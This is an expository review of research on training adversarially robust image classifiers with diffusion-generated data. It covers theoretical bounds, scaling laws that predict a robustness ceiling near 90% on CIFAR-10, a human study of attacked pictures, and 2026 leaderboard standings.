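$$\mathrm{Rob}_d(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x', x)\Big]$$

The robustness of a classifier $h$ is the average distance from a picture $x$ to the nearest picture that $h$ does not assign to $x$'s class. If $h$ is trained on a set of generated pictures, its robustness on real pictures is at least its robustness on that training set minus two penalties. The generalisation penalty is the change in robustness between the training set and new pictures from the same generator. The distribution-shift penalty is the change in robustness between the generator's pictures and real ones.

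Training on the original pictures involves no distribution shift, but 50,000 pictures are so few that the generalisation penalty is huge, as the 50-point gap that Schmidt and colleagues measured in 2018 suggests. A generator can supply enough pictures to almost eliminate this penalty, but it introduces some distribution shift. The generated pictures help overall if they are close enough to real ones.

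The theorem makes "close enough" precise. If the generated distribution $\tilde{D}$ and the real distribution $D$ have the same class proportions, then for any classifier

$$|\mathrm{Rob}_d(h, \tilde{D}) - \mathrm{Rob}_d(h, D)| \le \mathrm{cwd}_d(D, \tilde{D})$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance. For one class, such as frogs, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change per image that turns the generated images into the real ones. The conditional version averages this over the classes. The bound follows from the triangle inequality. If a generated frog is 0.3 from the real frog it is matched with and 1.0 from the nearest misclassified image, every misclassified image is at least 0.7 from the real frog. Any closer image would be less than 1.0 from the generated frog.

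It is hard to estimate this distance from samples, so the team devised a substitute called ARC. It is based on a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. An ordinary discriminator is useless for comparing generators, because even a four-layer network spots the pictures from every generator almost perfectly. The team therefore let an attacker alter each picture by up to ε before the discriminator saw it. If a small ε is enough to reduce the discriminator to guessing, the two distributions must be close. ARC adds up the discriminator's advantage over guessing across all budgets:

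$$\mathrm{ARC}(D, \tilde{D}) = \int_0^\infty \Big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon(D, \tilde{D}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\, d\varepsilon$$

where $\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon$ is the robust accuracy of the best discriminator at budget ε. In practice the team trained an 18-layer discriminator at each of several budgets and measured the area under the curve.

ARC was tested by training 18-layer classifiers on a million pictures from each of seven generators, and no real ones, then measuring robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The same classifier trained on the 50,000 real pictures scored 48.7%.

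| Generator | Robust accuracy | ARC | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 0.06 | 3.17 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 0.32 | 2.92 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 1.09 | 12.96 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 1.19 | 11.26 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 1.30 | 4.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 1.43 | 12.61 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 1.55 | 4.61 |

Ranking the seven generators by ARC matches their order in robust accuracy exactly, while ranking them by FID is off by 1.7 places on average. WGAN-ALP, for example, has the worst FID but the third-highest robust accuracy. This is good evidence that some kind of closeness to real images matters, though it comes from one dataset and one small network, and only 1.3 points separate the last three generators.

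ARC has weaker support from theory than from its ranking of generators. The team proved that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC, so a large ARC means that a generator's distribution is far from the real one. The bound on robustness would need proof that the two are close, which a small ARC doesn't provide. ARC is also less useful for choosing individual images. When the team used a robust discriminator to select the most realistic DDPM samples, robust accuracy rose by an average of 0.5 points under one threat model and 0.2 under the other.

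The seven classifiers were also trained without real pictures, and adding some can change the outcome. When the team mixed real and generated pictures, StyleGAN pictures reduced the robust accuracy of a 34-layer network from 53.1% to 52.5%, while DDPM pictures raised it to 60.6%. Gowal and colleagues gained almost 4 points from StyleGAN2. They tuned the proportion of real pictures separately for each generator, which may explain part of the difference.

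### Why pseudo-labels cost so little under attack

*Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) uses linear and logistic regression, which are simple enough for exact calculation, to explain why extra pictures with machine-made labels help adversarial training so much more than ordinary training. Neither the four conditions nor the bound explains this difference. Xing, Song and Cheng measured how far a trained model's loss under attack exceeds that of the best possible robust model, and split this excess into a label term, a generator term and an interaction between them. The label term comes from the labelling model's errors, and the generator term comes from sampling too few pictures or sampling from the wrong distribution.

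Linear regression shows why label errors do little harm in robust training. With true weights $\theta_0$ and learned weights $\theta$, the ordinary loss on an input $x$ is $(x^\top\theta - x^\top\theta_0 - \text{noise})^2$, which depends on the weights only through their difference. If a labelling model's estimate replaces $\theta_0$, all of its error passes to the model trained on its labels, so ordinary training on an unlimited supply of these labels only reproduces the labelling model.

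An attacker can alter the input but not the label. If the alteration is limited to ε in l-2 norm, the worst one adds $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert$ to the size of the error. For a given ε, this term depends only on the learned weights θ. So part of what the model must learn doesn't depend on the labels, and label errors matter less as the attack gets stronger. This fits the experiment with the 74.47%-accurate classifier.

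The remaining part depends on how the inputs are distributed. For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best robust weights are

$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I + c_\varepsilon \Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

where $c_\varepsilon$ is a positive number that depends on the attack. The formula shrinks the weights most in directions where the inputs vary little. Suppose two independent features both have a true weight of 1 and have variances of 4 and 0.25. With $c_\varepsilon = 0.5$, the robust weights are 0.89 and 0.33. An attacker can easily imitate the natural variation of the second feature, so a robust model relies on it less. An ordinary model keeps both weights at 1 and doesn't need to know the variances.

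Unlabelled inputs provide information about the variances. Xing and colleagues proved that any method's excess loss is at least a constant times the larger of two quantities: the unavoidable error in estimating $\theta_0$, and the unavoidable error in estimating $\Sigma$ multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$ and a constant. Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of $\Sigma$, and this matters more as the attack gets stronger.

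A generator trained on the original data adds no new observations of the inputs, but it can add assumptions about them, for instance that they follow a particular family of distributions. Xing and colleagues point out that adversarial training has no obvious way to use such assumptions directly, whereas a generator can build them into its samples. By analogy, a diffusion model's assumptions would be whatever tendencies its design gives it when it generates images that fall between the training images. This is probably the most direct explanation of why generated images help, although nobody has written down those assumptions for photographs.

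The same analysis covers poor generators. The error a generator adds is partly variance, which falls as the generated sample grows, and partly bias, which stays. A small number of poor samples can therefore still help against a strong attack, but a large number needs a low weight. The Gaussian blurs followed this pattern. With the right weight, a larger generated set is always better, so Xing and colleagues devised an algorithm that adjusts the weight during training.

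Their main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the original training data, which isn't true here. They treat generators trained on the same data case by case. The theorems also cover only linear models and l-2 attacks. In the follow-up *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing extended the theory to two-layer neural networks and found that they predict about as well as a linear model with a suitable penalty on large weights. This is closer to practice, but still much simpler than a 70-layer network trained on photographs.

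### Separation between classes

Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, argue that synthetic data from a different distribution can be better than synthetic data that matches the real distribution exactly. They used the Gaussian problem in which Schmidt and colleagues had proved that robust learning needs more data. The real examples form two clusters centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The synthetic examples form two clusters with the same spread but different centres, $\tilde{\mu}$ and $-\tilde{\mu}$, and a classifier trained on the real examples labels them.

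With a large synthetic sample, the robust error is lowest when $\tilde{\mu} = c(\mu - \varepsilon\mathbf{1})$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $c$ is positive. Subtracting ε from every coordinate allows for an attacker who pushes each number towards the other class. The error also falls as $c$ grows, so the best clusters are far apart. For clusters centred on $c\mu$ and $-c\mu$, with $n$ real examples in $d$ dimensions, a synthetic sample of size

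$$\tilde{n} \ge \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

is enough to bring the average robust error down to 0.1%. Doubling $c$ halves this number.

Simulation results were consistent with this. For the smaller of two sample sizes, robust accuracy was 68.4% with real examples, 65.6% with synthetic examples from the same distribution, and 76.0% with synthetic examples whose clusters were 1.5 times as far apart. For the larger sample, the advantage of the more widely separated examples over real ones shrank to 1 percentage point.

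These gains are not very surprising, because moving the clusters apart without increasing their spread strengthens the signal in each example, so the classifier needs fewer examples to average out the noise. But moving them in the right direction requires knowing where $\mu$ points, which is what the classifier is trying to learn. The simulation had access to the true $\mu$, which a generator trained on 50,000 photographs does not have.

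Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to photographs by adding a contrastive term to each denoising step of a diffusion model. The term pushes apart the features of images in the same batch. They then trained 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10 using images generated with and without this guidance by the DDPM and a faster sampling method called DDIM.

| Generator | Generated images | Robust accuracy, plain | Robust accuracy, guided |
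|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% |
| DDIM | 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% |
| DDIM | 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% |
| DDPM | 50,000 | 56.30% | 56.18% |
| DDPM | 200,000 | 58.28% | 58.62% |
| DDPM | 1 million | 59.03% | 59.74% |

In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, plain diffusion pictures added about 6 to 9 points to a baseline of 50.42%. Guidance made the result slightly worse with 50,000 DDPM pictures, although the paper describes guided pictures as better at every size. In the other cases it added 0.14 to 0.71 points, and some of these gains are within the variation between repeated runs. On a dataset of traffic signs, plain pictures raised robust accuracy from 46.03% to 56.01%, and guidance added another 0.26 points.

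Even these small gains may not come from separation between classes, since some versions of the contrastive term also push apart images of the same class, which makes the set more varied. BigGAN's images were easy to classify robustly, but training on them prepared classifiers poorly for real images, so separation alone does not seem to be enough. At best, it seems to add a small improvement when the generated images are already close to real ones.

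### Less robust overfitting

Generated images can prevent robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy, and this might be their only benefit. An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps test this. They trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of data from EDM, a newer diffusion model than the DDPM, and compared its best robust accuracy with its final robust accuracy. Every run lasted 400 passes and used 30% original images, except the one without generated data.

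| Generated images | Best pass | Robust accuracy at best pass | At last pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 10 million | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% | +0.09 |
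| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

The decline almost disappears with 200,000 generated images and is gone with 500,000, but preventing it accounts for only part of the gain. At the last pass, a million generated images add 18 points. Stopping the original run at its best pass, which needs no generated images, recovers half of that. The other 9 points come from a higher peak. The peak keeps rising after the decline has gone, by 1.77 points between 500,000 and 50 million images, which is well beyond the ±0.12 points that Wang and colleagues measured across repeated runs with a million.

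They describe the improvement beyond 500,000 generated pictures as insignificant and suggest that the network lacks the capacity to use more. The length of training probably matters as well. A run of 400 passes, each with 35,000 generated pictures, draws only 14 million. In the run with 50 million, the network therefore never saw most of the pictures, so the flat end of the table is weak evidence of what they could contribute. In runs with 20 million pictures and larger batches, the best robust accuracy rose from 63.69% with 400 passes to 67.31% with 2,400. Without generated pictures, doubling the length of training lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%.

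Generated data thus makes long training worthwhile. But "less overfitting" mostly redescribes the result. It doesn't explain why a million images from the DDPM prevented the decline in 2021 when the same number from two other generators did not. Something about the images themselves must matter.

### Simpler features

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, studied how generated data affects the features inside trained networks. Features are the long list of numbers a network computes for each picture, and a final layer uses them to pick the class. Huang and colleagues applied principal component analysis to these features, kept only the top $K$ directions, passed the result to the final layer and measured accuracy. They define the classification dimension as the smallest $K$ that preserves 99% of the original clean accuracy.

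A 28-layer network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 needed 14 directions without generated pictures and 11 with EDM pictures. Adding directions at first improves robust accuracy but eventually lowers it, apparently because attacks work mainly through the minor directions. Robust accuracy was highest at $K = 9$ directions for the network trained on original pictures and $K = 11$ for the one trained with generated pictures.

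The first network uses about five directions that improve accuracy on clean pictures but reduce it under attack. In the second, accuracy on clean pictures depends on 11 directions, and accuracy under attack is also best with 11. Training on generated data may therefore have made the second network rely less on features that are useful but fragile. However, the networks differ by only two or three directions on each measurement, and Huang and colleagues do not report how much these counts vary between training runs.

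A related effect appeared on ImageNet in an experiment with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's features from a few simple components at a time. Features were easier to rebuild when the network had been trained with generated images. This fits a hypothesis that networks store more features than they have separate directions for, so the features overlap and attackers exploit the overlap. If so, features that are easier to rebuild should also be harder to attack, but the experiment shows only that ease of rebuilding and robustness rose together.

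Huang and colleagues suggest that the dimension may be lower because diffusion pictures are easier to classify than real ones, as earlier work had found. They add that image quality, the usual explanation for why generated data helps, may not be the most important factor. They propose this idea for future research and did not test it by varying quality and ease separately. Low dimension can't be essential for robustness, because when they trained networks to imitate a diffusion model's internal features, without using generated pictures, the classification dimension rose from 14 to 42 and robustness still improved.

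### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations describe different parts of one process. There are too few original images, so a good generator replaces them with an almost unlimited sample from a slightly wrong distribution, and the network can no longer memorise its training set. Coverage and closeness describe how far that distribution is from the real one. Xing and colleagues' analysis of label errors explains why poor labels do only a little harm. Reduced overfitting and simpler features are effects inside the network, and either could result from a better training set without causing the gain.

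Researchers disagree about which pictures to generate. The closeness argument supports pictures that match the real distribution, while Ouyang and colleagues favour pictures whose classes are further apart than in reality. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because the closeness bound limits how much a given classifier's robustness can change between two distributions but doesn't identify the best distribution to train on. Their practical implications do conflict, and the evidence for closeness is stronger. The best and worst of seven generators differed by more than 20 points, while contrastive guidance made a difference of less than 1 point.

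Researchers also disagree about whether generated pictures help because they are hard to classify or because they are easy. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy on the training pictures fall as they added generated ones, and concluded that some of the generated pictures help because they are hard to classify robustly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the pictures help by being easy. Both could be right, since a set can be easier on average and still contain hard cases. The fall in training accuracy is weak evidence of difficulty, because a network can't memorise a million pictures as thoroughly as 50,000. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, DDPM pictures were somewhat easier to classify under attack than real ones.

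Whether image quality is the main factor depends on how quality is measured. The table of seven generators gives some support to the doubts of Huang and colleagues if quality means FID, which was a poor guide there, but it is evidence against those doubts if quality means closeness to real pictures by a measure such as ARC. Separating the effect of closeness from that of ease would require comparing sets of generated pictures that are equally close to real ones but differ in how hard they are to classify.

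## Better generators, more images and the ceiling

The 2021 recipe works with any generative model, so researchers could switch to better ones as they appeared. In 2023 Wang and colleagues used EDM, the elucidating diffusion model, which was released a year earlier. EDM needs only about 20 steps to generate an image, and its FID on CIFAR-10 is 1.97, compared with 3.17 for the DDPM. People can't tell the two models' images apart by eye, so it wasn't obvious that a classifier would benefit from the change.

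Wang and colleagues kept most of Rebuffi and colleagues' training procedure. The table compares the best robust accuracies Rebuffi and colleagues got from a million DDPM images with the results for EDM, all at a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Network depth | 1 million DDPM images | 1 million EDM images | 50 million EDM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 60.73% | 63.96% | 67.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 64.20% | 65.54% | 70.69% |
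| CIFAR-100 | 28 | 32.06% | 35.65% | 38.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70 | 34.64% | 38.69% | 42.67% |
| SVHN | 28 | 61.09% | 61.85% | 64.01% |

The first row compares the two generators most fairly, because both networks trained on 1 million generated images for 800 passes with the same batch size. Replacing the DDPM with EDM added 3.23 points. The last column reflects longer training as well as more images. On CIFAR-10, the 70-layer network reached 65.54% after 400 passes with 1 million images, 67.92% after 800 passes with 5 million, and 70.69% after 2,000 passes with 50 million. Much of this rise probably comes from longer training, because the 28-layer network gained only about 1 point from the same increase in images when trained for 400 passes.

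The 70-layer CIFAR-10 network was the first to exceed both 90% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy without extra photographs. The best network trained with extra photographs had reached 66.56% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 42.67% without extra photographs, compared with 36.88% for the best network trained with them. Under the l-2 budget for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy reached 84.86%.

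The generator's training data still matters. On TinyImageNet, an EDM trained only on that dataset's 100,000 images raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while an EDM trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. So most of the benefit on this dataset came from information outside the classifier's training set.

### Image quality and class labels

To isolate the effect of quality, Wang and colleagues generated several sets of a million CIFAR-10 pictures with EDM, varying only the number of denoising steps. Too few steps produce badly formed pictures. They also compared two ways of getting labels. A class-conditional model is given a class, such as "frog", and makes a picture of it, so the label is known in advance. An unconditional model makes a picture without being given a class, and an ordinary classifier labels it afterwards.

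| Denoising steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each column, a lower FID goes with higher robust accuracy. Going from 5 steps to 10 adds about 5 points, and going from 10 to 20 adds about half a point. Beyond 15 steps, several differences are close to the ±0.12-point variation between repeated training runs.

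Gowal and colleagues found FID a poor guide to robust accuracy when they compared different kinds of generator, and this experiment is consistent with that. BigGAN's images, with an FID of 13.78, had raised the 28-layer network's robust accuracy to 55.99%. The five-step EDM images have a far worse FID but gave higher robust accuracy, although differences in training make the comparison rough. FID seems to work best for comparing versions of the same model.

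Class-conditional pictures gave higher robust accuracy than unconditional ones at every number of steps, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Better image quality can't be the whole reason, because the class-conditional set made in 10 steps has a worse FID than the unconditional set made in 20 but gave higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%). The labels may explain the rest, since unconditional pictures are labelled by an ordinary classifier, which makes mistakes even when it is 96% accurate on real test pictures.

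Wang and colleagues tried CutMix and four other ways of altering training pictures, but none improved on simple cropping and flipping. CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%, although it had helped Rebuffi and colleagues' largest networks. The best share of original pictures was 30% with a million generated ones, but 20% worked slightly better with 5 million.

Generating the images takes less compute than training on them. EDM takes about 11 hours on four A100 GPUs to generate 5 million class-conditional images, so 50 million would take about 440 GPU-hours. Training the 70-layer network for 2,000 passes takes about 2,650 GPU-hours, roughly six times as much.

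### A scaling law for robustness

By 2023, researchers knew of three ways to raise robust accuracy (a larger network, more images and better images) but had no rule for dividing a computing budget among them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule by fitting a scaling law to many training runs. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's performance from the resources used to train it. Developers of language models already used scaling laws to choose the size of a model and the amount of text to train it on.

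The team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used EDM and two other diffusion-type generators, PFGM++ and DG. They deliberately made some of the data worse by limiting the number of denoising steps in EDM.

| Generator | Denoising steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 |
| DG | 20 | 1.65 |

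They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures. These runs used no original pictures, and with rare exceptions each network saw each picture once, so a larger dataset meant more distinct pictures. After training, they attacked the CIFAR-10 test set with 40 steps of PGD and recorded the TRADES loss.

Their main formula has one term for the network, one for the number of pictures and one that neither can reduce:

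$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

Here $L$ is the loss under attack, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The team first fitted $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $E = 0.48$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$ to 40 runs on DG pictures. This $\alpha$ is an exponent, not the share of original pictures. With these constants fixed, they then fitted the two quality exponents, $\epsilon = 0.16$ and $\zeta = -0.28$, to runs on EDM pictures made in 7, 10 and 20 steps.

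The last term is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of a given quality. Better images lower it, from 0.67 at an FID of 6.79 to 0.56 at an FID of 1.65. Because $\zeta$ is negative, worse images also make the middle term smaller, so adding more of them removes less loss.

The formula predicted the loss well on two image sets that the team had left out of the fitting, from PFGM++ and from EDM with 6 steps. It fitted the worst set, from EDM with 5 steps, badly, so the team also devised a more complex formula in which additional images lose their value sooner when their quality is low. This formula fitted all seven sets.

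### Spending the same budget on more pictures

The cost of training is close to

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,ND$$

where FLOPs are floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications. The usual rule for language models is $6ND$, and two things account for the difference. One is the attack. Running a picture once through the network is a forward pass. Each of the ten attack steps costs about two forward passes, because the trainer must also compute a gradient. One more pass gives the output for the clean picture. The TRADES loss adds two, and the weight update costs the equivalent of four. That makes 27, compared with 3 in ordinary training, so adversarial training costs nine times as much per picture. The other is the design of image networks, which apply each weight at many positions in a picture. Dividing 7,822 by 27 gives about 290 operations per weight in a forward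 pass, or about 145 multiplications with an addition each.

Wang and colleagues' 70-layer network has 267 million weights and trains on 100 million examples (2,000 passes over 50,000 pictures). By the rule, this takes about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. A network with 79 million weights needs less compute per example, so the same number of FLOPs can process 267/79, or about 3.4, times as many examples, for a total of 338 million.

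For pictures with an FID of 1.65, the formula predicts that this trade is worthwhile. Shrinking the network raises the first term from 0.064 to 0.085, and adding the pictures lowers the second from 0.109 to 0.082. The total loss falls by about 0.005, or roughly 0.4 points of accuracy gained. When Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of this size at about this budget, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, 0.9 points higher than the larger network's 70.69%. Once trained, the smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to classify a picture.

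This is a somewhat demanding test of the formula. When fitting it, the team left out networks that had fewer than 100 million weights and trained on more than 10 million good pictures, because the smallest networks could not make use of so much data. The 79-million-weight network falls in that excluded range. It also trained on one original picture for every seven generated ones, unlike the networks used to fit the formula, which may account for some of the extra gain.

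With good pictures, the formula implies that as the computing budget increases, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. The best network size is proportional to the budget raised to the power 0.48, and the best number of pictures to the budget raised to the power 0.52. A simpler method, which traces the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, gave exponents of 0.56 and 0.43 for PFGM++ pictures. For the worst EDM pictures, they were 0.73 and 0.27, so with poor data most of any increase in the budget should go to the network. By every method, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their data. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss.

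Using these results, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 94-layer network with 366 million weights on 500 million examples drawn from 300 million distinct generated pictures, plus the originals. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. By the compute rule, it took nearly seven times as much computation as Wang and colleagues' network and gained 3 points of robust accuracy.

Another network trained on 300 million generated pictures, each seen once, and no original ones. It reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy, a point above Wang and colleagues' best network. In 2021, a network trained only on DDPM pictures had reached 58.43% robust accuracy. A robust classifier therefore no longer has to train directly on the original pictures to do well, but real data is still needed because the generators learned from the 50,000 originals.

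### The plateau near 90%

If the network and the dataset grow without limit, only the floor remains. For pictures with an FID of 0, which no generator has achieved, the floor is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies with a straight line fitted to their runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The predicted ceiling of about 90% comes from a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%. At an FID of 1.65, the best of the seven settings, the loss floor of 0.56 corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. These accuracies are for the 40-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack usually gives results about 1 point lower.

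Accuracy would approach the ceiling extremely slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance (about 90%) would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs.

The estimate is so large because loss falls slowly as computation grows. When the budget is split optimally between model size and number of images, the loss above the floor is proportional to the budget raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), or about −0.12, so halving it takes about 365 times as much computation. The estimate is also very sensitive to the target accuracy. With the published constants, $10^{30}$ FLOPs give an accuracy of about 88.7%, while a target of 88% would need only about $10^{28}$. The conclusion that reaching the high 80s by scale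 alone is infeasible with these methods is firm, but the exponent of 30 is much less certain.

The 90% figure is also uncertain, because it lies 16 points above the most robust network anyone had trained and depends on the choice of formula. The more complex formula has a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87%. The simpler method has no floor. For PFGM++ pictures, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, below the 0.56 that the main formula treats as the lowest possible value. All three fit the existing runs reasonably well, so the runs alone aren't enough to determine where the loss stops falling, or even whether it stops above zero.

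The linear conversion from loss to accuracy can't hold everywhere either, since it gives an accuracy of 126% at a loss of 0. The line must bend at some point, and nobody knows whether it bends before 90% accuracy.

Extrapolating to an FID of 0 is also a problem because FID can't detect copying. The formula would predict the best possible result for a generator that only reproduced its training pictures. It is safer to read the 90% as an estimate for unlimited fresh pictures from the real distribution, extrapolated from a trend across a few related generators.

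### Attacked pictures that people also misread

Another reason to expect a ceiling is that the threat model assumes a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. If an attack turns a horse into something that people call a dog, a classifier that also says "dog" will be marked wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues call such pictures invalid.

To find invalid pictures among the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions in a web application. They worked in batches of 100 without a time limit and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, also labelled the attacked pictures. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the right label, or if one person gave it with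 high confidence. This left 1,902 valid pictures and 727 invalid ones.

About 39% of the invalid pictures were deceptive, meaning the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The others were ambiguous and showed no clear object. The attack used in adversarial training can have a similar effect. In one example, ten steps of PGD turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, so adversarial training may sometimes teach the network a wrong label.

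The three people correctly labelled an average of about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. Assuming the people would have labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is very close to the ceiling from the scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues present the two figures as supporting each other.

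The study is strong evidence that 100% is out of reach under this threat model. Three people are enough to show this, because anyone can look at the deceptive pictures, and the team has put some of them in a public online quiz. The study is weaker evidence for a ceiling at 90%, for several reasons.

The three participants belonged to the team that had predicted a ceiling. With 2,629 pictures, chance variation between pictures is small, but three people are too few to show how much judgments differ from person to person. They had little training, and some may have misread small, blurry pictures that a more practised person would recognise.

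The attack also doesn't account for all the human errors. Bartoldson and colleagues report that average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. This means people labelled 85% to 89% of the clean pictures correctly, depending on whether the 25% is a relative fall or percentage points. They would have made roughly 300 to 400 of their 950 or so errors without the attack. This is plausible because the set includes 632 pictures that the network misclassified even when clean, and pictures that are hard for a network are often hard for people. About 3 or 4 of the 9.5 missing points may come from pictures that were unclear before the attack.

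Counting invalid pictures rather than human errors would give a different ceiling of 92.7%, because 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, are invalid. This count could be too low, because nobody checked the 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly. Some of those may also have changed their apparent class.

The attack was aimed at the network, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, their figures don't show how people would perform if someone attacked human vision directly. The set of invalid pictures also depends on the network, since AutoAttack would make different changes for another one. Earlier research found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid pictures may rise as classifiers improve.

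A limit around 90% is therefore plausible, but the close match between 89.8% and 90.46% is partly luck. Other reasonable choices give 87% for the scaling law and almost 93% for the human study.

Without the 727 invalid pictures, the best network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. The gap between them hardly changes, at about 17 points, so invalid pictures explain little of it. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid pictures from the benchmark and designing attacks that don't change a picture's true label.

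### The leaderboards in 2026

In early April 2026, the 73.71% network still ranked first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for changes of up to 8/255. The top ten entries each used between 20 million and 300 million generated images. The best entry that used extra photographs instead ranked 11th, with 66.56%. The highest entry for which RobustBench lists neither generated images nor extra data ranked 38th, with 58.09%. It was more than 15 points behind the leader, although the leader is also a larger network.

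On CIFAR-100, the 70-layer network from 2023 was still first in RobustBench, with 42.66% robust accuracy after a newer attack lowered its score by 0.01 points. The top six entries all used 50 million generated images or built on a network that did. The seventh used extra real data and scored 36.88%. The best entry with neither generated images nor extra real data scored 32.52%.

MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network by suppressing small variations in its features, was second in both tables. On CIFAR-10 it raised the leading network's AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered it to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, so the apparent gains on both datasets came from weaknesses in AutoAttack.

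Neither table had an entry newer than 2024. The tables don't include every published classifier, so they can't prove that progress has stopped, but they are consistent with the slow improvement that the scaling law predicts. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra photographs, the record rose from 66.10% in 2021 to 71.07% in 2023, reached by a modified version of Wang and colleagues' network. It rose by another 2.6 points in 2024, with almost seven times the computation that Wang and colleagues had used.

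### Choosing fewer pictures

If more computation brings so little, another option is to get the same robustness from fewer pictures. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) observe in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* that classifiers trained with extra data typically need two to four times as many passes to converge. They attribute this mainly to the extra pictures, which make the weight updates more erratic than the original pictures do. They propose keeping only pictures near the boundary between two classes, where a small change is most likely to alter the classifier's decision, along with enough others to prevent overfitting to the boundary.

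The team first trains an intermediate classifier on the original labelled pictures. The simplest version of the method then keeps the extra pictures about which this classifier is least confident. The version that worked best instead uses k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar points, to cluster the pictures by their features inside the network. It then favours pictures from the region where the clusters leave the class most uncertain. Both versions require generating the whole pool first. To avoid this, the team also fine-tuned a DDPM to produce pictures near the boundary directly.

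Ghosh and colleagues report nearly the same robust accuracy with a tenth to a fifth of the extra data and about a quarter to a third of the total running time. On SVHN, a tenth of the DDPM images, chosen with k-means, did about as well as the full set.

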